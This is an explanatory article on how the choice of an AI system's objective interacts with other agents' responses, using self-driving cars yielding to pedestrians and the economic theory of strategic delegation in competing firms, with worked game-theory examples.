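# Choosing an AI system's objective when other agents respond to it

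## What changes when others respond to an AI system's objective?

An AI system's objective is the quantity that people build, train or instruct it to maximise, such as minutes saved on a journey or revenue from a web page. Other people, firms and AI systems see how the system behaves and adjust their own behaviour. For example, pedestrians learn which cars stop for them, and sellers learn what raises their ranking on a shopping site. The outcome depends on these adjustments as well as on the system, so an objective that looks best when nobody else changes their behaviour can turn out worse than another once they adapt.

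A few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, are useful here. Take a navigation app whose objective function is the number of minutes it saves its user. The *designer* chooses the objective and judges the outcome by their own interests, which may differ from the objective. Here the designer is a firm that wants subscriptions. An *agent* is any person, firm or AI system that chooses actions, such as the app or a motorist who drives without it. A *best response* is the action that best serves an agent's objective, given what the others do. If everyone else takes the motorway, the best response may be the side road. An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium) is a set of actions, one per agent, each a best response to the others. Traffic reaches an equilibrium when so many cars have moved to the side road that no driver would gain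 by switching. An agent makes a *commitment* when it chooses before others act, cannot take the choice back, and the others can take it into account. For example, a town makes a commitment when it sets concrete bollards across the side road, and drivers then plan around them.

### The designer's problem

Let t stand for the objective and x for the actions of the agents who respond to it. W(t, x) measures how good the result is by the designer's own standards. If nobody responded, x would stay at some fixed value x₀, typically the behaviour that the designer observed before releasing the system, and the problem would be:

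choose t to maximise W(t, x₀).

When others respond, x moves with t, and the problem becomes:

choose t to maximise W(t, x), where x is an equilibrium of the game that t creates.

Now x depends on the objective, so the designer has to work out what people would do under each candidate objective before comparing them. Data on what people do today may be a poor guide.

The formula assumes that others can see or infer the objective. One objective may also allow several equilibria, in which case the designer cannot determine the result from the objective alone. Nor may the designer control t exactly. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out that an AI agent may have information about its own objective that its designer lacks.

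### A car that always yields

Consider a self-driving car and a pedestrian who wants to cross its path. The pedestrian's payoffs, which are invented, look like this:

| | Car yields | Car does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1 | −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the car's objective puts so much weight on avoiding collisions that the car always yields, and the designer loses 1 from the delay each time it stops. The pedestrian gets 1 by crossing and 0 by waiting, and so crosses every time. If the designer tested the car among pedestrians who usually wait for traffic, x₀ would be "wait", and the designer would forecast a car that hurts nobody and hardly ever stops. In equilibrium x = "cross", and the car stops at every encounter. Always yielding may still be the right choice, but the designer loses 1 per encounter, which the test would not have revealed.

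Now suppose the car fails to yield with probability p. Crossing is then worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p to the pedestrian, who therefore waits if p exceeds 1/1,001. This threat harms nobody if every pedestrian knows p and reasons this way, but small children, people reading their phones and visitors who have never heard of the rule will sometimes step out anyway. In a city with 100,000 such encounters a day and p just above the threshold, if one pedestrian in a hundred steps out regardless, the cars would hit about one person a day, which no designer should accept in exchange for fewer delays.

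A fine for crossing changes the pedestrian's payoffs without changing the car's objective. If the fine costs the pedestrian 20 and the police catch one offender in ten, the expected penalty is 2. Crossing is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the pedestrian waits even though the car would have stopped. Some unwanted responses can therefore be remedied without changing the objective, although the designer may need a city council to impose the remedy.

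The idea behind the example comes from the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball. His *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) observes that existing analyses of self-driving cars had ignored strategic interactions with other road users, and uses game theory to study them. It treats the crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. In his model, the pedestrian yields to a car with a human driver. When the car is self-driving, as UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* recounts, the pedestrian asserts the right to cross and wins.

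The difference is human fallibility. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary for planners, explains that pedestrians today give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or inattentive. In the example's terms, human drivers have a p above zero that nobody chose. Engineers who eliminate that fallibility make the street safer but also remove the deterrent.

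Millard-Ball saw the result as mixed. Cities could put up fences, remove crosswalks and enforce jaywalking laws, which would all serve the same purpose as the fine. They could also accept slower cars and give more streets to pedestrians. The choice depends on whose W is used, because a robotaxi company counts the delay as a loss, while a city may count the easier crossing as a gain.

### How people have responded so far

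There is some patchy evidence that people adapt as the model predicts. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes people in San Francisco who block Waymo robotaxis by taking advantage of software that keeps the car still while a person is close. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found the cars overly cautious, which let other vehicles cut in. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of self-driving cars than in front of human-driven ones.

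*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Pedestrians gave way in 46% of avoidance events with self-driving cars, against 37% with human-driven cars. The paper suggests that people may be warier of vehicles whose decisions they do not yet understand. If so, the conflict is smaller than it looks, because an equilibrium describes people who already know how the car behaves, and these pedestrians may still have been learning.

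*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a version of the threat on a real vehicle. The vehicle's controller uses Sequential Chicken, a model from *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018). In the model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point, and at every step each chooses to go slow or fast. Penalties are measured in seconds. The penalty for yielding is the time lost, and the penalty for arriving in the same space is some larger number. In equilibrium, each side becomes more likely to yield as the gap closes, but is never certain to.

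Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. They yielded more at closer distances, much as the model predicts, except within the last metre. But the penalty that best fitted their behaviour was only 3 seconds, and people would surely give up far more time than that to avoid a real collision. Soni and Fox suggest that participants trusted the safety operator on board to prevent an accident, and may also have been avoiding the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close. Discomfort would be a far more acceptable threat than injury, but the car would have to use it more often. If the loss in the worked example is L instead of 1,000, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + L), so a loss of 3 deters pedestrians only if the car presses on more than a quarter of the time.

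The experiment cannot show that such a threat stops people from pushing in, because it had no comparison group facing a car that always yielded. The vehicle also moved at only 0.2 metres per second. The human operator, however, would always yield, and participants responded much as Millard-Ball predicts. The operator made three emergency stops, and the participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have behaved less aggressively without the safeguard.

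Waymo has changed how its cars drive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, who says the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He says this is necessary for expansion in San Francisco and that cars which drive too passively become disruptive. The case shows a designer revising a system's behaviour in response to real traffic. But Ludwick does not say that people were exploiting the cars, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from other road users adapting to them.

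### Buyers respond too

Customers also respond to the objective when they decide whether to buy the car or ride in it. SFist reports that Doug Fulop sat in a Waymo for six minutes while a man punched at its windows. The car drove off only when the attacker had stepped far enough away, and Fulop stopped using Waymo at night. The company lost some of his business because of a rule that protects people outside the car.

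*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) studied the same pressure through six online surveys of US residents about cars that must choose between killing their passenger and killing several pedestrians. In one survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to own such cars but preferred a car that protects its occupants for themselves. In the last survey, with 393 participants, the median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without regulation, and 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties.

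Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that, if self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that makes them minimise casualties could lead to more deaths through slow adoption than it prevents in the rare dilemmas. As an invented example, suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year, that a complete fleet of casualty-minimising cars would kill 10, and that a complete fleet of cars that favour their occupants would kill 12. At any fixed level of adoption, the casualty-minimising car is better. But suppose 20% of drivers would switch to it, while 60% would switch to the protective car. Yearly deaths would then be 80 + 2 = 82 with the casualty-minimising car and 40 + 7.2 = 47.2 with the protective one. If adoption of the casualty-minimising car stays at 20%, the protective car saves more lives once its own adoption passes about 20.5%.

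This whole argument depends on the gap in adoption, and the surveys measured intentions, not purchases. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that the gap reflected opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and might not persist. They also asked about cars that people own. Someone hailing a robotaxi may care more about the fare and the wait than about what the car would do in a dilemma that will almost certainly never arise.

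### Preferences as a design choice

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) cites this adoption argument in support of a much broader proposal, that researchers should treat an agent's preferences as something to design. Economics, and the AI research that builds on it, generally takes those preferences as given. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer accepts that this works for chess or poker, where the rules define winning. Systems deployed in the world have no such rules, and objectives that seem natural can go wrong. A classifier that maximises accuracy may discriminate against a subgroup, and a social media feed that maximises positive feedback may leave society more polarised. Conitzer would also have researchers design the agent's beliefs and even its boundaries, such as whether each car is an agent serving its owner or all cars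 of one make form a single agent.

He also notes that whoever designs the algorithm has strong commitment power and might as well use it. Security agencies already do this with software that computes the best randomised strategy to commit to for patrols or inspections, rather than an equilibrium of a game in which both sides move at once.

Conitzer's paper is a research agenda and does not show that designers can predict responses well enough to benefit from the freedom to choose an AI system's objective. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether AI agents will require new equilibrium concepts and whether they will let their preferences be altered at all.

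### Four situations

The designer's problem depends on who responds and what they can influence. In the simplest case, one agent faces rivals, as when a shop's pricing software competes with other shops. Here x consists of the rivals' prices. The shop's owner may gain by giving the software a goal that differs from their own, because of how the rivals will react. Economists call this strategic delegation.

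A designer may instead set the objectives of several agents that interact. Then t becomes a list, t₁ to tₙ, and x consists of the actions of the designer's own agents. Conitzer imagines two cars of the same make passing each other. Each does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both drove defensively. Their maker can reprogram both cars. Giving each agent a nearly ideal objective does not always produce a good outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, construct a game between two agents that jointly provide a service and care almost exclusively about its quality. Each has a slight incentive to supply the lower-quality part, and in the only equilibrium the service has the worst quality available.

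When one system judges many people, x is their conduct. A lender's scoring model that rewards old bank accounts gives applicants a reason to keep old accounts open, whether or not this makes them more likely to repay. The lender has to consider what the score will measure once applicants know how it works.

People's reports can also determine the objective itself. The designer chooses a rule f, people submit reports r, and the system receives the objective t = f(r). For decisions about patients, Conitzer suggests asking people for relative judgments and combining the answers into a single objective. Someone might judge, for example, that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another. A participant who knows the rule may exaggerate to pull the result their way. The rule f is therefore a mechanism, and the designer has to choose it knowing that the reports are best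 responses to it.

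## When does it pay to give an agent a goal that is not one's own?

Strategic delegation means giving an agent a goal that differs from the designer's own, such as setting a shop's pricing software to maximize something other than the shop's profit. It benefits the designer when the gain from how rivals respond exceeds the loss from the agent departing from the designer's interests.

### Tying one's own hands

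The idea comes from the study of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this but would accept less than $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,000 leaves him $4,000 better off, but at any higher price he would lose more than $1,000, so he would walk away. A seller who has seen the bet does best to accept $16,000.

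An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. A board of directors might authorise its agent to pay at most $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for several months. Alternatively, the agent may have different incentives from the person it represents. In Schelling's example, a car insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the insurer has to protect its reputation for future claims.

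The commitment works only if the other side sees it. Otherwise, as Schelling points out, the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing. The two sides' commitments can also conflict. If the seller has meanwhile made a binding promise to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from one.

Schelling's essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, says the book fundamentally influenced the development of game theory. In the 1980s, economists applied the idea of an agent with different incentives to firms whose owners hire managers. The main papers are by John Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. Economists already had several explanations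 for why managers do not always maximise profit. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* recounts that these papers added a strategic one.

### Owners choose goals, then managers compete

Fershtman and Judd's model has two firms. Each has an owner, who cares only about profit, and a manager, who makes the daily decisions. First, both owners choose their managers' goals at the same time. The managers then compete, knowing each other's goals and the state of the market. The owners are the designers and the managers are the agents. The mathematics would be the same if the managers were pricing programs.

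An owner tells the manager to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales,

where sales means revenue and the owner chooses the weight α. With α = 1 the manager has the owner's own goal, which this section calls an honest goal. Since profit is sales minus costs, the formula simplifies to

sales − α × costs.

A manager with α = 0.8 therefore behaves exactly like a profit maximiser whose unit cost is 20% lower than it really is. Choosing α amounts to choosing the unit cost the manager acts on, k = αc, where c is the true unit cost.

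The owner still judges the outcome by true profit. An unusual goal does not make the manager more expensive, because the owner can adjust the fixed part of the salary until the manager earns what other employers would pay.

One solves the model backwards, first finding what the managers would do under every pair of goals, and then finding which goals the owners would choose, given that they can foresee this.

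### When firms choose quantities

Suppose that both firms sell the same product and that each manager decides how much to produce. The price is p = 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs, and each unit costs 1/2. Manager 1 works with the cost k₁ and so maximises (1 − q₁ − q₂ − k₁) × q₁. The best response is

q₁ = (1 − k₁ − q₂)/2,

and manager 2's is the same with the numbers swapped. Solving the two equations together gives

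q₁ = (1 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3 and q₂ = (1 − 2k₂ + k₁)/3.

If both owners set honest goals, k₁ = k₂ = 1/2. Each firm produces 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each firm earns a profit of (2/3 − 1/2) × 1/6 = 1/36.

Now let owner 1 choose k₁ to maximise firm 1's true profit, (p − 1/2) × q₁. Substituting the outputs above and setting the derivative to zero gives

k₁ = (2 − k₂)/4.

If manager 2 still maximizes profit, owner 1 chooses k₁ = 3/8, a weight of 0.75 on profit. Manager 1 then produces 1/4, and manager 2 responds by cutting output from 1/6 to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, but firm 1 sells so much more that its profit rises to 1/32, while firm 2's falls to 1/64.

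Owner 2 can do the same. When both owners choose their best k, the equation k = (2 − k)/4 gives k = 2/5, which corresponds to a weight of 0.8 on profit and 0.2 on sales.

| Cost that each agent works with | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 1/64 ≈ 0.016 |
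| Both 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 = 0.020 | 1/50 = 0.020 |

Both firms earn less than if neither owner had changed the manager's goal, but neither owner can gain by changing it back alone. If owner 1 restored the original goal while manager 2 kept working with 2/5, firm 1's profit would fall further, to 4/225, or about 0.018.

Buyers gain consumer surplus, which is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay. In this market it equals half the square of total output, so it rises from 1/18 (0.056) to 2/25 (0.080). That gain of 0.024 exceeds the two firms' combined loss of 0.016. Fershtman and Judd also show that when one firm has lower costs than the other, delegation shifts more of the production to it, which lowers the average cost of production.

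The incentive to distort the goal disappears for a monopolist, which has no rival to influence, and nearly disappears for a firm with very many rivals, which can hardly influence them. In Fershtman and Judd's analysis, the weight on profit is about 0.91 with ten firms in this market and about 0.99 with a hundred.

### When firms choose prices

Now suppose that each manager sets a price and that the products differ enough that a slightly cheaper firm does not win every customer. Demand for firm 1's product is q₁ = 1 − p₁ + p₂/2, and demand for firm 2's is q₂ = 1 − p₂ + p₁/2. To keep the numbers simple, assume production costs nothing. Profit then equals sales revenue, so reweighting the two would change nothing. Instead, the owner makes the manager count a fictitious charge k for every unit sold. As costs shrink to zero, Fershtman and Judd's formula for firms with positive costs approaches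 the same result.

Manager 1 maximises (p₁ − k₁) × (1 − p₁ + p₂/2), and the best response is

p₁ = (1 + k₁)/2 + p₂/4.

With honest goals, both prices are 2/3, each firm sells 2/3 of a unit, and each makes 4/9, or about 0.444.

If only owner 1 departs from this, its best charge is k₁ = 5/56. Firm 1's price rises to 5/7 (0.714), and manager 2 responds by raising firm 2's price to 19/28 (0.679). Firm 1's profit rises slightly, to 0.446, while firm 2's rises to 0.460, so the rival gains more than the firm that changed its goal.

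For any k₂, owner 1's best charge is k₁ = (5 + k₂)/56. When both owners choose this way, both charges are 1/11. Each firm then sets a price of 8/11, sells 7/11, and earns 56/121, or about 0.463. Both firms earn more than with honest goals, and prices are higher even though the owners made no agreement. Consumer surplus falls from 8/9 to 98/121, a loss of about 0.079, roughly twice the firms' combined gain of 0.037.

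In Sklivas's model, too, delegation moves firms that compete in quantities towards perfect competition and firms that compete in prices towards collusion.

### Strategic substitutes and complements

In both markets, each owner wants the rival to compete less hard, but what brings this about differs between the markets. When firm 1 produces one more unit, manager 2's best response is to produce half a unit less. Economists call such actions *strategic substitutes*, meaning that when one side does more, the other's best response is to do less. When firm 1 raises its price by 1, manager 2's best response is to raise firm 2's price by 1/4. Prices here are *strategic complements*, because when one side raises its price, the other's best response is to raise its price too.

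The owner of a firm that competes in quantities therefore wants an aggressive manager, because the rival will respond by producing less. In the price market, an aggressive manager would provoke a price cut, so the owner wants a gentle one. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) generalize this in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* to symmetric games with a single equilibrium. The agent should do more than an honest agent would if the rival's response to this benefits the designer. Otherwise it should do less.

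The rule applies well beyond prices. In Fershtman and Judd's example, if a firm's advertising causes its rivals to advertise less, its owner should give the manager extra incentives to advertise. Competing owners may even want to distort their managers' incentives in opposite directions. If firm 1 sets a price while firm 2, for technical reasons, sets a quantity, firm 1's owner will push for more output and firm 2's owner may push for less.

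### Why a small distortion nearly always helps

These examples assume linear demand and one kind of contract. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove a much more general result in *What to maximize if you must*. In almost every game with smoothly adjustable actions, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of that distortion benefits the player if the other players can see it and their own goals are undistorted.

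The reasoning needs only one derivative. Let τ be the size of the distortion, with τ = 0 for an honest goal. The agent's action is x(τ), the rival's action is y(τ), and the designer's true payoff is π(x, y). As τ moves away from zero, the payoff changes at the rate

(∂π/∂x) × x′(0) + (∂π/∂y) × y′(0).

The first term is the direct effect of the agent acting differently. At τ = 0 the agent is already choosing the best x for the designer, so ∂π/∂x is zero and the term vanishes. The second term is the effect of the rival's response, which in general is not zero. A small τ with the same sign as the second term therefore raises the designer's payoff.

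In the quantity market, firm 2's response to a small distortion of the agent's goal raises firm 1's profit by much more than the distortion itself lowers it. Suppose owner 1 lowers the agent's cost figure slightly, from 1/2 to 1/2 − ε. If firm 2 kept producing 1/6, firm 1's profit would be 1/36 − ε²/4. With firm 2's response, it is 1/36 + ε/18 − 2ε²/9. For ε = 0.01, firm 1 would lose 0.000025 if firm 2 didn't respond, but it gains about 0.00053 when firm 2 does, which is about twenty times as much.

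"Almost every" here means that a game picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Real markets are not picked at random, though. A game is an exception if the rival's action does not affect the designer or the rival does not respond, because the second term is then also zero.

The theorem also doesn't show how large the gain is or in which direction to distort the goal. In the price market, the owner who acted alone raised profit by less than half a percent. An owner who mistook that market for a quantity market, and made the agent undercount its costs by 5/56, would lose three times as much as the correct distortion would have gained. A designer who is unsure how rivals will respond may therefore do better to give the agent the designer's own goal.

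Whether a tiny distortion of an agent's objective helps also depends on whether the other agent can adjust its action gradually. The pedestrian in the previous section could only cross or wait, and a car that fails to yield with a probability slightly below 1/1,001 does not deter them. A tiny distortion of the car's objective therefore achieves nothing. The designer would have to consider larger distortions, and the direct losses from those are no longer negligible.

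Heifetz and colleagues were mainly interested in evolution. Economists such as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman had argued that competition drives out firms that do not maximise profit, even if nobody sets out to maximise it. The theorem undermines this argument wherever firms can observe each other's goals, because a firm whose goal differs slightly from profit can earn more than one that aims only at profit, and so spread at its expense.

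The companion paper calculates where the process ends in a family of games that includes the price market above. Agents who overestimate the return on their own actions by a certain amount take over the population. In the price market that amount is 1/11, the same charge that the two calculating owners chose. The quantity market is at the edge of the range the paper covers. The formula gives 1/10 there, which is equivalent to treating the cost as 2/5 when it is really 1/2. So firms that copied whichever pricing program earned the most could end up with the same distorted goals without anyone intending it.

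### What the rival has to know

Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract. They defend this by arguing that contracts rarely change, so managers would learn each other's incentives over time, and that every owner wants the incentives to be known. If rivals never learn of the goal or notice its effects, the distortion costs its owner money without changing what rivals do.

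A rival may only need to notice the effects of an agent's goal. Heifetz and colleagues point out that, in games like these, agents who repeatedly give their best response to the other's last action will reach the equilibrium even if they know nothing about each other's goals. In the quantity market, suppose manager 1 acts as if the cost were 3/8 and manager 2 uses the true cost. Manager 1 first produces 0.229 against firm 2's 1/6. Manager 2 then cuts output to 0.135, manager 1 raises output to 0.245, and the two approach 1/4 and 1/8. In the first round firm 1 makes 0.024, less than the 0.028 it would make with an honest goal, so its owner has to accept lower profit while the rival learns.

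The goal also has to last. Once firm 2 has cut its output to 1/8, the owner of firm 1 would like to switch the agent back to an honest goal. The agent would then produce 3/16, and firm 1 would make 9/256, or 0.035, instead of 0.031. A rival who expects the switch has no reason to stay at 1/8. Schelling saw a similar weakness in the buyer's bet: the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it. An owner who can quickly rewrite a program's goal has the same problem, and may need a contract or a technical barrier to changing the goal to make the commitment believable.

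These defences are in some tension with the model, because learning takes repeated encounters and the managers in the model meet only once. If they met indefinitely, honest agents could do well without any delegation. Each could produce 1/8 and threaten to flood the market if the other produced more. The price would be 3/4, as under a cartel, and each firm would make 1/32. Many other outcomes would also be equilibria, which is why Fershtman and Judd left repeated play aside and why the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues gives no prediction there. An owner cannot work out what a new goal will achieve without knowing which equilibrium it will lead to.

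### Fixing the action instead of the goal

An owner could also order the manager to produce a fixed quantity instead of giving the manager a goal, as in Schelling's example of the agent with fixed instructions. If firm 2's manager must produce 1/6 whatever happens, owner 1 cannot influence firm 2's output and does best by producing 1/6 too. If owners can write such contracts and know the market perfectly, the honest outcome becomes an equilibrium again.

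Fershtman and Judd show that the outcome in which both agents work with 2/5 also remains an equilibrium. But they argue that owners would recognise their common interest and settle on fixed quantities, which earn each firm 1/36 instead of 1/50.

Uncertainty about the market gives an owner a reason to set a goal for the manager instead of fixing an output. Suppose the price is 1 − b(q₁ + q₂), where b depends on the size of the market and the owners do not know b when they write the contracts. Under delegation, each firm's equilibrium output is 1/(5b), so an owner cannot specify it in advance but can specify the equilibrium weight on profit, which is 0.8 whatever the value of b. Setting a goal therefore lets the owner influence the rival and still leave the manager free to respond to the market. Other kinds of uncertainty weaken the incentive to set a goal that differs from the owner's. For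 instance, when the firms' costs are uncertain and move independently, owners choose goals closer to their own.

This defense is unnecessary in the price market, because both firms earn more there with distorted goals than they would by fixing the honest prices. Fershtman and Judd conclude that their theory may be more relevant to markets with differentiated products. If they are right, buyers have less reason to welcome delegation than the quantity market suggests, because the result that delegation raises prices is the more robust of the two.

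### Goals that include the rival's profit

Fershtman and Judd let a manager's goal depend only on the results of the manager's own firm. They reasoned that a firm knows its own figures better than its competitor's, and that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit could be illegal, because it would help the firms to collude. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, drop this restriction. Their managers maximise

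own profit + θ × rival's profit,

and the owner chooses θ. A positive θ makes the manager considerate towards the rival, and a negative θ makes the manager hostile.

The price market above is a special case of one of their examples. The firms in that market can also compete in quantities, so the two kinds of competition can be compared directly.

| Managers choose | Price with honest goals | Profit with honest goals | θ that owners choose | Price with delegation | Profit with delegation |
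|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.667 | 0.444 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| Quantities | 0.80 | 0.48 | −1/5 | 0.75 | 0.469 |

The outcome no longer depends on whether managers compete in prices or quantities. Owners make price-setting managers considerate and quantity-setting managers hostile, and both markets end at a price of 3/4 and a profit of 15/32. Buyers pay less than they would under honest competition in quantities, but more than under honest competition in prices.

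The reaction curve, which shows an agent's best response to each action by its rival, explains this. An owner who picks a goal for an agent in effect picks a point on the rival agent's reaction curve. Reweighting profit and sales can shift a manager's own curve but cannot change its slope, so Fershtman and Judd's owners cannot make a price-setting manager behave like a quantity-setting one. Putting weight on the rival's profit does change the slope. In Miller and Pazgal's model, this gives owners enough control to produce under price competition the behaviour they would choose under quantity competition, and vice versa.

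The theory no longer predicts a particular outcome if owners have slightly more control. Suppose they can set both the position and the slope of the reaction curve, for example by giving separate weights to their own revenue and the rival's. Miller and Pazgal show that any combination of positive prices and quantities consistent with demand can then be an equilibrium.

This can happen in the first quantity market, where the unit cost is 1/2. Suppose each agent produces 0.13 when its rival does, and changes its output by about 0.85 units for each unit change in the rival's. An owner who considers expanding knows that the rival will expand too, so 0.13 is the most profitable output. The price is 0.74, and each firm makes 0.0312, almost exactly half of what a cartel would make. To behave this way, each agent would have to treat its unit cost as 0.96 and subtract about 2.7 times the rival's revenue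 from its own.

Few owners would think of such a goal, and Miller and Pazgal accept that the incentives behind some equilibria may be unreasonable. They note that ruling out certain kinds of behaviour shrinks the set of equilibria. Fershtman and Judd's precise answers, a weight of 0.8 in one market and a charge of 1/11 in the other, therefore depend on the short list of goals they allowed. A software designer can choose from a much longer list, so those numbers are a weaker guide to the goals that competing programs would receive.

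## What if others cannot see or trust the objective?

As the previous section explained, a distorted goal helps only by changing how rivals act. If a shop's owner secretly gives the pricing program such a goal, competing shops have no reason to change their prices, so the distortion only hurts the owner.

### Why a secret goal has no effect

A rival who cannot see the agent's goal might still guess that it is distorted. Suppose firm 2 expects firm 1's agent to be aggressive and cuts its output in advance. Firm 1's owner would then earn more by secretly giving the agent a goal that matches the owner's true interests, as the figures for the quantity market showed. If firm 2 works this out, it will not expect aggression. Firm 1's owner gains by departing from any goal firm 2 expects, unless firm 2 already expects the agent to serve the owner's true interests, so both firms end up where they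 would have been without delegation.

Katz (1991) generalized this argument in *Game-Playing Agents*. He concluded that contracts outsiders cannot observe do not work as commitments if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and if the employer and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. For example, a firm may pay its salespeople by commission because it cannot watch how hard they work. Rivals who know the trade will expect hard selling without reading any contract, because the firm would have paid commission even if it had no rivals. Similarly, if an AI developer can measure clicks but not satisfaction, competitors may be able to guess that its recommendation system optimizes for clicks.

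### When the rival can see that there is an agent

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation helps even though outsiders cannot observe it. The benefit depends on whether the agent receives incentives or fixed instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the arrangement.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a bargaining example. A proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and the responder $5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

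Suppose the responder can hire an agent for less than $4 in total. A tough contract pays the agent to reject the low offer and accept the high one, while a weak contract pays the agent to accept either. The proposer can see that there is an agent but not which contract the agent has. The high offer brings him $1 for certain, while the low offer brings him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. He therefore makes the high offer if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is below one in five.

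This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires a tough agent and receives the high offer. In the other, she hires nobody, because the proposer would assume any agent was probably weak. Koçkesen and Ok find the second kind implausible. A responder who wanted to accept $1 could do so herself without paying an agent, so a proposer who meets an agent should conclude that the agent is tough. Game theorists call this inference, from a visible choice to a hidden one, forward induction.

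The tough contract also remains stable when it is secret because keeping it doesn't lower the responder's payoff. Once the proposer makes the high offer, the agent accepts it under either contract and never has to carry out the threat to reject the low one. In the quantity market, by contrast, an aggressive goal changes how much the agent produces every day, so the owner has a reason to drop it in secret.

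Koçkesen and Ok prove that the example generalises to a large class of games in which players take turns, if hiring an agent is cheap enough. Delegation can then let players benefit from threats they would not carry out themselves. But secret contracts still change nothing when both sides move at once and the game has a single equilibrium. The results of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas, in which managers choose at the same time, therefore depend on rivals knowing the managers' goals.

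The laboratory evidence is inconclusive. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an experiment with a bargaining game of this type, but according to Koçkesen and Ok, its results do not really fit any of the theories. They add that participants who delegated could not play for themselves instead, so the proposer could infer nothing from the hiring of an agent.

### When the signal is slightly unreliable

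A rival may see a commitment but occasionally misread it. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight chance of such errors eliminates the advantage of moving first.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example. The leader can press or hold back, and the follower can give way or stand firm. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

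| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader presses | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at once, the leader holds back, because that gives it 1 more whatever the follower does. Expecting this, the follower stands firm, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move perfectly, the leader presses, the follower gives way, and the leader gets 5.

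Suppose instead that the follower misreads the move 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will press will treat any signal that the leader held back as an error, and give way. But a leader who knows that the follower will give way regardless does better to hold back and collect 6, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to press. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is the one where each gets 4, just as if the follower could not see the move at all.

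Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding randomised choices. Let ε be the probability of an error. In another equilibrium, the leader presses with probability 1 − ε. The follower gives way after a signal that the leader pressed. After the opposite signal, the follower gives way with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

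Because the leader sometimes holds back, a signal that it has done so is now as likely to be true as false, and the follower has a reason to take it seriously. With ε = 0.01, the leader presses 99% of the time and earns about 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect visibility. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

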